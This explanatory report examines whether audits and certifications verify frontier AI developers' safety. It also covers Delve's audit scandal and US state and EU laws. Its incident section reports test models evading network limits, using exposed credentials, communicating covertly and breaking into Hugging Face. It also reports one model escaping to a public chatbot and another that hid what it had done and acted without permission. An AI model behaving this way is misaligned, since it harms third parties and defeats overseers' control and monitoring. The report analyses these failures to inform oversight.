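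The first audit has two stages. Auditors first read the company's documents and check that it is ready, then interview staff and sample records to see whether people follow the procedures. The certificate lasts three years, with a surveillance audit every year, as Salesforce's *ISO 42001:2023* explains. ISO published a standard for the certifiers themselves, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification*, only in 2025, after Amazon had obtained its certificate in November 2024.

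### SOC 2 reports

SOC 2 comes from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A company describes its system and the controls that protect it, and an accounting firm gives an opinion on them. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a particular date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually three months to a year.

Suppose a company's rule is that people who leave lose their access within a day. For a Type 1 report, the accountants check that the company has a sensible procedure for doing this. For a Type 2 report, they also pick some of the people who left during the period and look up when each account was closed. If the company failed to close accounts on time for 10% of leavers, a sample of 25 has a 93% chance of including at least one of them. If it failed for only 2%, the chance is 40%. Sampling is therefore more likely to reveal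 habitual neglect than a rare lapse that a thief could exploit.

SOC 2 Type 2 reports are fairly strong evidence that controls have not lapsed over time, because they cover a period of normal operation. OpenAI's *Trust Portal* lists the company's latest report as covering 1 July 2025 to 30 June 2026. The previous report ended on 30 June 2025, so there is no unexamined gap between the two. Only customers with an account can read the full report.

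Outsiders therefore don't see the most useful part of a SOC 2 report, which is the list of tests and any failures. The accountants can qualify their opinion if the failures are serious, but a company with a qualified opinion could still truthfully announce that it had undergone a SOC 2 examination. OpenAI goes further and states that its auditor confirmed that its controls align with industry standards.

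A SOC 2 report must cover security, and the company also chooses which of four other subjects to include. OpenAI's report covers security, availability, confidentiality and privacy, but not processing integrity, which is whether a system handles data completely and accurately. Processing integrity is the subject closest to whether a product gives correct answers, although accountants wrote it with things like payment systems in mind and would struggle to apply it to a chatbot.

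### FedRAMP and its 20x route

FedRAMP checks the security of cloud services that US federal agencies want to use. Its levels (Low, Moderate and High) reflect how much harm a breach could do. Under the older route, a provider wrote long descriptions of hundreds of controls, paid an approved assessor to test them and found a federal agency to sponsor the application. This often took more than a year.

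The General Services Administration, which runs the programme, announced a faster route called 20x in March 2025. Providers on this route do not need a sponsor. According to OpenAI (2026), they demonstrate a set of "Key Security Indicators", automate much of the checking and give the government continuing evidence of how the service operates. OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise and its API, through which other companies' software uses its models, received Moderate authorisation by this route in April 2026. Each agency still decides whether to use them.

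Automated evidence is a promising answer to drift. A program can check hourly that every staff account requires a second proof of identity, whereas an auditor might look once a year. But this works only for things a computer can read, which don't include whether managers listen to a worried engineer.

OpenAI's FedRAMP authorisation covers separate government versions of ChatGPT and the OpenAI API, which the company's *Product compliance status* (2026) lists as "ChatGPT FedRAMP" and "OpenAI API FedRAMP". Federal users could access GPT-5.5 through these versions as soon as OpenAI announced the authorisation. FedRAMP assessors examine the security of the service that runs the model, not the model's capabilities.

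### Who holds what

Words in quotation marks are the companies' own, except for Anthropic's SOC 2, where they come from a Texas government certificate.

| Company | Credential | Stated scope |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | ISO/IEC 42001, from Schellman (January 2025) | None in the announcement |
| Anthropic | SOC 2 Type 2 | The "production environment" that hosts Claude |
| OpenAI | ISO/IEC 42001 | "consumer and business AI products and models" |
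| OpenAI | SOC 2 Type 2 (period to June 2026) | "its API and ChatGPT business product services" |
| OpenAI | FedRAMP 20x Moderate (April 2026) | Government versions of ChatGPT Enterprise and the API |
| Google | ISO/IEC 42001 | "Google Cloud Platform, Google Workspace, and Gemini (App)" |
| Microsoft | ISO/IEC 42001, from Mastermind | "Azure AI Foundry Models and Microsoft Security Copilot" |
| Microsoft | ISO/IEC 42001 | "Microsoft 365 Copilot and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat" |
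| Amazon | ISO/IEC 42001, from Schellman (November 2024) | "Amazon Bedrock, Amazon Q Business, Amazon Textract, and Amazon Transcribe" |
| IBM | ISO/IEC 42001, from Schellman | "IBM Granite language models" |
| xAI | Security questionnaire (January 2026) | Grok |

A company's absence from the table does not mean that it has no certificate. Meta and the leading Chinese developers may well hold some.

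The xAI entry is the weakest. *Listings for xAI* (2026), from the Cloud Security Alliance's industry registry, shows a questionnaire about security controls that the provider fills in itself, answering yes, no or not applicable. xAI has also described the business editions of Grok as compliant with SOC 2, according to Briefly's *Is Grok enterprise ready?*, a summary of press coverage.

Amazon and Microsoft hold certificates for cloud platforms that also offer other developers' models. Microsoft's scope includes OpenAI's models, for example, which is evidence of how Microsoft manages those models on its own servers but not of how OpenAI trained them. Amazon similarly warns cloud customers on its AWS page *ISO/IEC 42001:2023* that they are not "automatically certified by association".

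### Whether any scope reaches training and research

Much of the case for certifying developers rests on risks that arise outside any finished product, such as sabotage by an insider. But none of the scope statements in the table mentions training runs, research computers or internal deployment.

Schellman, which certified Anthropic, Amazon and IBM, says companies generally scope their ISO certificates around the systems customers use, because customers are usually the ones asking for the certificate. It adds that a company can choose a broader scope.

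OpenAI may have done so. OpenAI's *Security & privacy* describes the company's role under ISO/IEC 42001 as "AI producer and AI provider". In the standard's list of roles, a provider supplies AI products or platforms, while producers include developers, designers, testers and evaluators. The scope therefore seems to include at least some model building, though it is less clear which models. A model that OpenAI uses only internally falls outside the scope if "consumer and business" describes the models as well as the products, but might fall inside if the phrase describes only the products.

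The scope of Anthropic's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is harder to determine. Anthropic's (2025) announcement of the certificate lists policies for how it designs, develops and deploys AI systems among the key elements, which suggests that development is at least partly in scope. But neither the announcement nor the entry in Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) defines the boundary. Anthropic also lists ISO/IEC 42001 among its credentials on a help page that covers only commercial products such as Claude for Work and the API. Readers can request the certificate through Anthropic's online Trust Center to check whether it covers a research model.

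The scope of IBM's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate lists its Granite models by name. IBM's announcement, *IBM becomes first major open-source AI model developer to earn ISO 42001* (Gauthier and Leist), describes an audit of governance policies, data practices and technical safeguards, so the auditors probably looked at how IBM prepares its training data. But Granite is a family of openly available business models that are much less capable than frontier models. Google's scope lists products and does not mention Google DeepMind, the division that trains Gemini.

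The security credentials have narrower scopes. OpenAI's certificate under ISO 27001, the standard for information security management, covers the systems that support its API, ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu. The company's list of eight enterprise products with security credentials, updated in July 2026, omits the ordinary consumer version of ChatGPT. The Texas Department of Information Resources' *Texas Risk and Authorization Management Program Certification* (2026) gives the best public description of the scope for Anthropic. It lists Claude in a "production environment" that has had a SOC 2 Type 2 assessment. A production environment is the set of computers that serves customers, and companies commonly keep it separate from the computers on which researchers train and test new models.

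A certificate may not cover research or internal deployment, but outsiders can't rule out that it does, since a company can include more in its certificate than it mentions in its marketing.

### A dangerous-capability finding under audit

Suppose that evaluators at a certified developer find that a new model gives a novice substantial help in making a dangerous virus. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor who visits three months later would first establish whether the model is in scope. If it isn't, the auditor might not pursue the matter further. If it is, the auditor would have plenty to ask about under the standard.

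| What the auditor would ask | What a good answer would leave open |
|---|---|
| Did staff assess the risk by the company's written method and keep a record? | Whether they gave the model enough time, tools and extra training to bring out its full ability |
| Did they compare the result with the company's risk criteria? | Whether the criteria are strict enough |
| Did they consider foreseeable misuse and the effects on society? | Whether they foresaw the right misuse |
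| Did the company choose controls, and justify any that it left out? | Whether the controls would stop a skilled attacker |
| Did the designated managers approve the plan and accept the remaining risk? | Whether anyone should have accepted it |

These questions could expose a company that had ignored its evaluators' report or released the model before anyone signed the plan. The auditor could then record a nonconformity, meaning a failure to meet a requirement, and the company would have to find the cause and correct it.

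The standard requires a risk assessment process that can produce "consistent, valid and comparable results", so an auditor with the right expertise could argue that a test that missed half of what a model can do is not valid. But the standard contains no method for measuring a model's ability to help with a virus, and sets no level of ability at which a company must stop. The auditor would have to rely on personal judgement to dispute the view of the developer's specialists.

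Developers set the decisive thresholds in documents they write themselves. Anthropic's safety frameworks, for instance, cover chemical and biological weapons and the automation of AI research. On a page updated in July 2026, Anthropic presents its certifications as "independent validation of our risk frameworks". This description is fair if it means that an auditor has checked that the company has a process and uses it. But a reader could easily take it to mean that an outside expert has agreed with the thresholds, which the standard does not require.

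The biggest difference from nuclear licensing is who decides whether the risk is acceptable (last row of the table). In Britain, a company that wants to bring fuel to a new reactor must convince ONR that this is safe. Under ISO/IEC 42001, the developer's own managers decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The text of the standard would allow them to accept a small risk of catastrophe and keep the certificate, if their criteria allowed it and no law forbade it.

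### How hard the audits are to pass

IBM completed the certification process for Granite in under three months, with no nonconformities. Patil reports in *AWS successfully completed its first surveillance audit for ISO 42001:2023* that Amazon's first surveillance audit, in November 2025, produced no findings.

Neither result proves that the auditors were lenient, because large technology companies have years of practice with audits. The audit firm Sensiba's *What Is ISO/IEC 42001?* points out that the AI standard has a similar structure to ISO 27001 and that the two audits draw on some of the same information. A company with an ISO 27001 certificate may therefore already have much of what the AI standard requires, such as internal audits and regular management reviews.

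It is hard to interpret a clean result without knowing how often companies fail. Companies announce certificates but have no reason to announce failed audits. An applicant with a serious nonconformity can normally correct it before the certifier makes a decision, so a bad first audit usually just delays certification. This is sensible if the purpose is to improve companies, but it also means that nearly every persistent applicant may eventually pass.

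Certifiers' confidentiality rules remove another source of evidence. Schellman's *ISO Business Policy* lets anyone check whether a client's certificate is valid or suspended, but keeps complaints about Schellman and its clients confidential unless a court orders otherwise. If an engineer at a certified developer reported that colleagues were falsifying test records, the public might eventually see a suspension or might see nothing.

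Some certifiers openly state how little they promise. EY CertifyPoint (2026) explains on a certificate it issued to Google under ISO 9001, the quality standard, that certification relies on samples, so the certificate does not express "any form of assurance on the performance of the organization being certified". The certificate also covers only certain processes for business customers of Google Cloud. The disclaimer is partly meant to protect EY CertifyPoint from lawsuits, but it also accurately describes what a sample of records can support.

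### The allegations against Delve

Delve, an American start-up, sells software that helps companies prepare for audits under SOC 2, ISO 27001 and other schemes. In March 2026 an anonymous writer, DeepDelver (2026), alleged in *Delve* that the company produced false evidence, wrote the auditors' conclusions for them and sent customers to audit firms that approved the reports without proper checks.

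According to The American Bazaar, Delve rejected the accusations and said that independent, accredited auditors issue the compliance reports, not Delve. The company said that customers could bring their own auditor or pick one from its network, and that the supposed fake evidence consisted of templates.

The allegations remain unproven. In *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam*, Oliver had not verified them but thought them specific enough to take seriously, and blamed a market that had turned SOC 2 into a "checkbox exercise". Delve later left Y Combinator, the start-up programme that had backed it, according to *The Delve Scandal* by Captain Compliance, which sells compliance services. Delve's departure does not prove the allegations, since an investor may part with a start-up for other reasons.

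Even if Delve did nothing wrong, its business shows where the system is vulnerable. A young company often needs a SOC 2 report before a large customer will sign a contract, so it wants the report quickly. Delve promised certifications in days instead of months. An audit firm in such a platform's network gets a steady supply of clients, which it may lose if it is slow or strict. The plants in Gujarat created a similar incentive by paying their own pollution auditors.

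One alleged sign of fraud was that different clients' reports were nearly identical. Keeping reports confidential protects honest companies' secrets, but it also helps dishonest auditors hide such copying, because a customer who receives only one report cannot notice it. An accreditation body or regulator that collected hundreds of reports could find the copied passages in minutes.

The case is not evidence against Schellman, Mastermind or the other firms that audit large developers, which have established reputations to lose. But frontier developers buy services from many smaller companies and may rely on those companies' certificates. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that companies may face legal exposure if a certificate they relied on turns out to be flawed.

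### Customers' data and basic security

A hospital that wants to send patients' records to an AI service needs to know who can read them, whether the provider encrypts them, and what happens when an employee leaves or a server fails. It can get good answers before it signs a contract by reading a SOC 2 Type 2 report from a competent auditor. The auditor can test each control, and the requirements are fairly well settled. FedRAMP does much the same for government departments and saves each of them from repeating the whole assessment.

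Developers also use such credentials to screen their suppliers. Anthropic, for example, requires suppliers that store its data or host its infrastructure to undergo independent security audits and hold recognised certifications. It evidently finds the certificates useful for this purpose, even though it knows their limits from being certified itself.

The security controls that keep strangers out of customers' conversations also make it harder to copy the model weights from the same servers. But SOC 2 doesn't require a company to withstand a foreign intelligence service, the threat that governments worry about most. A second copy of the weights may also be stored on a research cluster that the auditors didn't examine.

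ISO/IEC 42001 requires a certified developer to name the people responsible for managing AI risk, record how it assessed each risk and keep the managers' approval on file. Those records would be valuable to a later, stricter examiner with the power to demand them, since inspectors at Hamaoka had almost none to work from.

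## Observed conduct: incidents, warnings and outside reviews at frontier developers

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. At the time, OpenAI held an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, a SOC 2 report and a FedRAMP authorisation. It has since published a long account of the incident, and reporters have seen some of its emails, so outsiders can compare those credentials with what its staff did.

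### Eight weeks of warnings

The models looked for the answers to a hacking test by getting round the limits on their internet access, sharing what they learned with one another and using login details exposed online.

Staff had several chances to stop the models. OpenAI states in its technical report on the incident that an internal team saw a model communicating through an unauthorised channel in late May, and models reaching the internet when they shouldn't have. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders correctly traced the activity to the hacking test, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it.

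After another alert on 5 July, responders found that somebody had taken administrator-level control of an internal service. They shut the service down and fixed the vulnerabilities they knew about. The leaders of the response did not know about the models' communications or understand their significance. The tests resumed on 7 July, and the next day models were back on the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into Hugging Face.

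Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI's staff made the connection only on 20 July, after a further alert, and the company disclosed it publicly the next day. OpenAI was much more open than it had been about a 2023 breach of an internal forum, which it disclosed to staff and the board but not to the public, according to ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach*.

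The 27 June decision looks worse in hindsight than it probably did at the time. A hacking test is supposed to produce activity that looks like hacking, so the responders already had an innocent explanation, as staff at Davis-Besse did for the acid on their coolers. The 7 July restart is harder to excuse, because by then the responders knew that an internal service had been under hostile control.

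OpenAI's accounts differ slightly on whether it should have responded faster. The technical report concedes that early signals "could have" led to a faster response, while OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published the same day, says they "should have" and also admits weaknesses in how staff escalated the warnings. How OpenAI classified the breach may have been part of the problem. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, the company explains that it first understood the breach mainly as a security problem, and only later as a case of models pursuing their tasks in ways nobody wanted.

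OpenAI already had software that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. It used the software on many training runs and most internal coding work, but not on these tests. The company calculates that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but OpenAI had improved the software using what it learned from the incident, so the calculation is weaker evidence of how well the software would catch something new.

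### What employees had told their managers

Months before the Hugging Face incident, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives, worried that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during testing. The New York Times reported this in September 2026 after seeing the messages, and *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces the article's opening paragraphs. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. According to the employees, the company added no security measures.

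OpenAI's spokesman responded that the company takes every safety concern seriously and has internal channels for raising them, according to *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the Times article. The emails are better evidence than later recollections because the people who wrote them didn't know what would happen. But outsiders haven't seen the whole exchange and don't know how many other warnings executives received and acted on. The executives' reported reason was a release date, which is the same kind of pressure that investigators found at Davis-Besse and Hamaoka.

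In late September the same company scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, after its researchers raised safety concerns. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reports that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and more likely to proceed without permission. This time managers put the warning ahead of the schedule, but they did so two months into a public scandal, and it is hard to know whether this decision or the earlier one is more typical of the company.

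Days later OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety team. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR. Forlini (2026) reports both sides in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. OpenAI alleges a pattern of mishandling sensitive information and does not link the dismissals to METR or the incident. Korbak says the company told him, though not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. The third, Jasmine Wang, says she was told the reason was that she had opened an executive's email. She says she had been given access for recruiting and that the IT department never removed it, though she had asked.

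The three also feared that OpenAI would give outside auditors less access. The company denies abandoning its safety commitments, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Outsiders can't settle who is right about the dismissals. But an employee who believes OpenAI fired Korbak for talking to METR will be more careful with the next auditor, even if the belief is false.

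### Drift, scope or a missing requirement

The SOC 2 report and the FedRAMP authorisation cover services for customers, but the breach began in a research environment. The 27 June alert came three days before the SOC 2 period ended, but accountants sampling the controls on ChatGPT's business products had no reason to look at it. The model mainly responsible was a research prototype that only a few staff used.

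GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, also took part, but without the safeguards that customers get. When OpenAI later repeated the test with its customer set-up, the models' tendency to attack outside infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. Evidence about how a product behaves can therefore be a poor guide to how the same weights behave in the laboratory.

ISO/IEC 42001 is a harder case because OpenAI's scope, as worded, may cover some research. If it did, an auditor could have asked who had assessed the risk of these tests and who had accepted it. Executives who replied that testing had to go ahead were arguably accepting that risk, but it is not known whether they followed a written method.

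OpenAI's published rules did not require much more. Its main safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework*, required safeguards during development for models whose dangerous capabilities reached the "Critical" threshold. For models at the lower "High" threshold, the main rule concerned deployment. The company's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, covers externally deployed models and includes internal ones only "in some cases", where a model might circumvent oversight. It lists ISO 42001 among the standards that inform the company's approach.

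The company also had an incident response plan. It covered triage, investigation and external reporting, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. But OpenAI set out only after the breach to clarify when staff must escalate a model's misbehaviour, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it.

The main fault was therefore an unclear requirement, and the narrow scope of the certificates made an outsider less likely to notice it. Wider scope alone might not have helped, because an auditor checking the 27 June alert against the old plan could have found that staff had responded, investigated and reached a decision, all as required. There is little sign of drift in the strict sense, since no evidence has emerged that OpenAI once monitored these tests and then stopped.

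Some of the other allegations are closer to what the certificates cover. According to 杨's summary, independent researchers told the Times that they had found flaws exposing staff messages, source code and ChatGPT users' conversations, and that OpenAI did not at first take their reports seriously. OpenAI says it acts on such reports immediately. If Wang's account is accurate, the company also failed to remove access that an employee no longer needed, and removing such access is the kind of control that SOC 2 auditors sample.

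Research systems are not fully separated from customers either. *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026) describes a wider review in which OpenAI found that its research models had sent training and test data to outside services. OpenAI had to remove user images from hosting sites. If those images came from its customers, their data had moved from the kind of systems auditors examine to research systems the auditors may never have seen.

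### Pauses and safety cases

OpenAI responded much more forcefully to the breach than it had to the warnings. It had stopped all work on the research model by 25 July, and three days later its chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that the attack had forced a pause in training, as Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) reports. The largest planned training run of its kind was still on hold in late August. Such delays are expensive, so they are better evidence of commitment than a new policy document would be.

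Safety culture may not be the only reason OpenAI slowed down. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites a second reason, early evidence that the company's forthcoming Astra model might reach the Critical threshold for hacking. OpenAI was also under legal pressure. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed the company and that others had asked it to preserve documents.

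On 20 September another model found a gap in its network restrictions during a training task and reached a public chatbot. The monitoring software raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later, according to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). OpenAI stopped the run, then paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company announced the wider pause hours after disclosing that its agents had also behaved unexpectedly on federal websites over the summer. OpenAI ended the pause on 1 October.

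By then OpenAI had a safety case for its training, as a nuclear operator has for its reactor. The Indian news agency IANS, in *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), quotes the company as saying that the case assumed the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The model did reach the internet, and monitoring detected it. The incident was easier to interpret because the assumptions were written down, and it plainly contradicted the argument for continuing. The on-call staff in June had no such document, which could have helped them.

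These safety cases are still immature. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published eight days after the escape, calls them an aspiration and acknowledges that it will be difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. In November the company described safeguards for the research, internal use and release stages. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), training now takes place offline, and staff can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* adds a review before a model moves to the next stage.

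The halt time is a good requirement to audit because anyone with access can order a halt and time it. The reviews are harder to assess. Under the Preparedness Framework, an internal group advises on safeguards, the company's leaders can reject its advice, and a board committee oversees the leaders' decisions, which don't need an outside regulator's agreement.

### Incidents at other developers

After the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 runs of its own hacking tests and found three incidents in which Claude models had reached real systems, 北京商报 reports. They happened in an outside partner's test environment that was not properly isolated from the internet. The two companies affected did not know until Anthropic told them. Anthropic then moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work and suspended non-essential training.

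Anthropic searched its old records voluntarily, which is a good sign. But it had apparently missed the incidents when they happened, and its safety depended on a contractor's network settings, which a certificate limited to Anthropic's own offices would not have covered. Meta has disclosed a comparable case, according to Sabin, and 杨's summary also names Google.

The same summary reports more than ten worrying incidents at OpenAI, the most of any developer. OpenAI's practice may have been worse, but its models may also have run more tests with more freedom, or its staff may have looked harder, since the company was notifying dozens of third parties as its review went on. Anthropic's three incidents amount to about one in 47,000 runs, but the two records can't be compared without the number of runs at OpenAI.

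### Ratings and outside reviews

Several groups publish ratings that compare developers. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, asks a panel of experts to grade companies using public documents and the companies' answers to a questionnaire. In the December 2025 edition of its AI Safety Index, Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+, Google DeepMind received a C, and the other five companies received grades in the D range. No company scored above a D for its plans to control AI that could threaten human survival.

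OpenAI ranked near the top of the index seven months before the breach. This doesn't discredit the index, which compared companies with one another and gave none of them a high mark. But the panel could not have known that some internal tests ran without monitoring, because no public document disclosed it.

SaferAI, a French non-profit organisation, grades the safety frameworks. In 2025 its researchers scored twelve of them against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other industries, and the results ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted all the best practices found across the twelve would have scored only 52%. The scores help identify what the documents leave out, such as a level of capability at which development must stop, but they do not show whether companies follow the documents.

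Reviewers with inside access can go further. In 2025 METR reviewed a report in which Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe by sabotaging the company's work. METR agreed with the conclusion but disputed some of the reasoning. Such a review is more demanding than a rating because the reviewer can reject a step in the argument. This review was still about the risk from the models, and it covered the company's practices mainly as safeguards.

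Brundage and colleagues found that outside assessments of frontier developers rarely reach governance or safety culture, and the Hugging Face case fits that finding. OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to investigate, and they studied why the models misbehaved. The public account of why people let the tests continue comes from OpenAI, which says it is still reviewing its processes, and from employees who spoke to reporters. No outside body has yet investigated that question in the way GAO investigated Davis-Besse.

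### Frameworks that keep changing

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve companies with published safety frameworks. The companies revise them often, usually tightening some requirements while loosening others. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced stronger requirements for showing that safeguards are sufficient, along with a provision letting the company adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable protection. In September 2025, Google DeepMind extended its framework to cover models that might manipulate people or resist being shut down.

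In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training more capable models whenever its safeguards fell behind. It argued that one developer's pause would achieve little if others carried on, and committed to publishing regular risk reports instead. The argument may be correct, but anyone who had relied on the promise lost it, and no outside body had to agree to the change. This is the same weakness seen earlier in JCO's rewritten manual.

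### Can anyone measure safety culture here?

Nobody could establish whether scores on a staff survey, the obvious instrument, predict anything, because there are fewer than a dozen frontier developers, compared with 63 nuclear sites. AI companies also pay many employees partly in shares, so employees could lose money if their honest answers damaged the company. Public letters are even less useful as a survey. Axios reports that more than 1,100 employees of frontier companies signed one about US policy in July 2026, but the signatories were self-selected and the letter did not report on their own employers.

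Interviews reveal more about how a company actually works, as the panel that compared Boeing's managers with its workers found. Most of what the public knows about dissent inside OpenAI comes from reporters' interviews, but those over-represent people with a grievance. An auditor's interviews would understate dissent if, as the dismissed employees say, their former colleagues are now afraid to speak.

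The number of whistleblower reports is also a poor measure of how well a developer is run. A company with many internal warnings may be badly run, or its staff may trust that somebody will listen. A more useful measure is how many warnings led to an investigation and a reasoned answer, but outsiders don't have that number for any developer.

The handling of near misses is the most promising measure, because it leaves records with times on them. OpenAI's disclosures allow a rough comparison:

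| Date in 2026 | What staff learned | What the company did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Models were communicating and reaching the internet without permission | Did not stop the activity |
| 27 June | Suspicious activity came from a hacking test | Let the test continue |
| 5 July | An internal service was under hostile control | Shut down the service; resumed tests two days later |
| 19 July | Models were misusing internal credentials | Stopped the tests; found the link to Hugging Face the next day |
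| 20 September | A model had reached a public chatbot | Stopped the run; later paused work on its most capable models |

The responses became faster and more cautious. But outsiders know about the events in the first three rows only because a disaster followed and OpenAI chose to describe them. Hundreds of other alerts may have led to the same advice as on 27 June and proved harmless, or led staff to stop a test that would have gone wrong. To judge the company's habits, an examiner would need a random sample of all its alerts, especially those that staff closed without acting.

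## Laws and agreements that already oversee the developer

No American law yet sends an examiner into a developer to draw such a sample. But several laws now place duties on the company as a whole, and from 2028 Illinois will require an annual outside audit. Six companies have promised the White House that they will hire auditors sooner. None of these arrangements leads to a certificate or requires a developer to pass an outside examination before training or releasing a model.

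| Instrument | Who it covers | What they must do | Who checks | What failure costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers with a model trained on more than 10^26 operations and yearly revenue above $500 million | Publish and follow a safety framework; report critical incidents within 15 days | State officials | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Largely the same companies | Largely the same, but report incidents within 72 hours | A new office in the state's financial regulator | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
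| Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, from January 2027 | Largely the same companies | As in New York, plus an annual audit; the framework and audit start in 2028 | An auditor the developer hires | As in New York |
| EU AI Act | Companies offering general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 operations | Evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the weights | The European Commission's AI Office | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
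| White House accord, September 2026 | The six companies that signed | Adopt internal controls, hire an auditor and set up a board committee | The auditor and the committee | No penalty announced |

### Three state laws and one audit

Under all three state laws, a large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. California and Illinois define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The developer chooses its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. It is legally required to follow its published framework, but it can change it. In Illinois, it can do so without outside approval, but must publish the change and a justification within 30 days.

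Akerman, a law firm, notes that neither California nor New York has a clear way to verify that a developer follows its own framework. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, defends California's approach as a first step. It argues that companies have much of the technical expertise and that a government that acts too early may entrench bad rules. Under the California law, companies therefore disclose what they do, and officials can check their claims. The report accepts that California will need more capacity for evaluation. These points make a good case for disclosure, but they also explain why California could not yet certify a developer.

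Illinois goes further by requiring an auditor with technical expertise in frontier model safety to report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the Act and explain any deviations (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). An outside expert who signs such a report comes close to certifying the company. The developer then has 30 days to publish a redacted copy of the report and send it to the state.

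In a version that predates the governor's signature, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other and from making the fee depend on the result. These rules are sensible, but the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, as the polluting plants in Gujarat did. The auditor can read unredacted documents, though the developer may restrict note-taking and copying. The text grants access to "materials" but doesn't mention interviews with staff, through which the Boeing panel found the gap between the company's manuals and its practice.

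The audit should reveal whether a developer ignores its own framework, but it does not assess whether the framework's thresholds are strict enough, which outsiders also need to know. A developer can be fined for skipping the audit. A bad report does not stop it from training models, although the state attorney general could use the report as evidence in a lawsuit.

Under one Illinois provision, from 2027 a large developer may not develop or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying a fee. Although this resembles a licence, the statement mainly identifies the company and its contacts, so the provision works more like a register of companies than a reactor licence.

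The definitions also leave gaps. In the same version of the Illinois bill, as in California's law, losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. OpenAI's models injured nobody when they broke into Hugging Face, so OpenAI would have had to report the breach only if it met another part of the definition, for instance if the models had deceived the company to escape its monitoring and had materially increased catastrophic risk. The framework has to cover only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, which leaves out most of 2026's Claude models.

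Levi and colleagues note that the Trump administration strongly opposes state laws that regulate AI developers. But Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed, and MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI backs the three-state model as the basis for a national standard, an approach it calls "reverse federalism". A company can comply with three nearly identical laws much more easily than with fifty different ones.

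### The EU's rules for models and for quality systems

Under the EU's AI Act, a model triggers the requirements, but most of them apply to the company behind it. Because the Act gives little detail on how to manage systemic risk, independent experts drafted a Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. A company that signs the code can use it to show that it complies with the Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

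The safety chapter covers much of what a certifier of developers would want to see. A company sends the AI Office its safety framework and a report on each model, names the people responsible for each risk and, in most cases, brings in outside evaluators. It also promises to promote a "healthy risk culture". The code's suggested signs of one include anonymous surveys showing that staff are comfortable raising concerns. American nuclear regulators still have no settled way to measure such a culture after twenty years of trying, so the AI Office will probably find it easier to check the named responsibilities.

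Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine these companies. It can also demand documents and test a model itself. It can order a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the EU market, much as the FAA could ground the 737 MAX. But the Commission's AI Office doesn't approve developers in advance, so if it has taken no action against a company, it may be satisfied with that company or may not have examined it.

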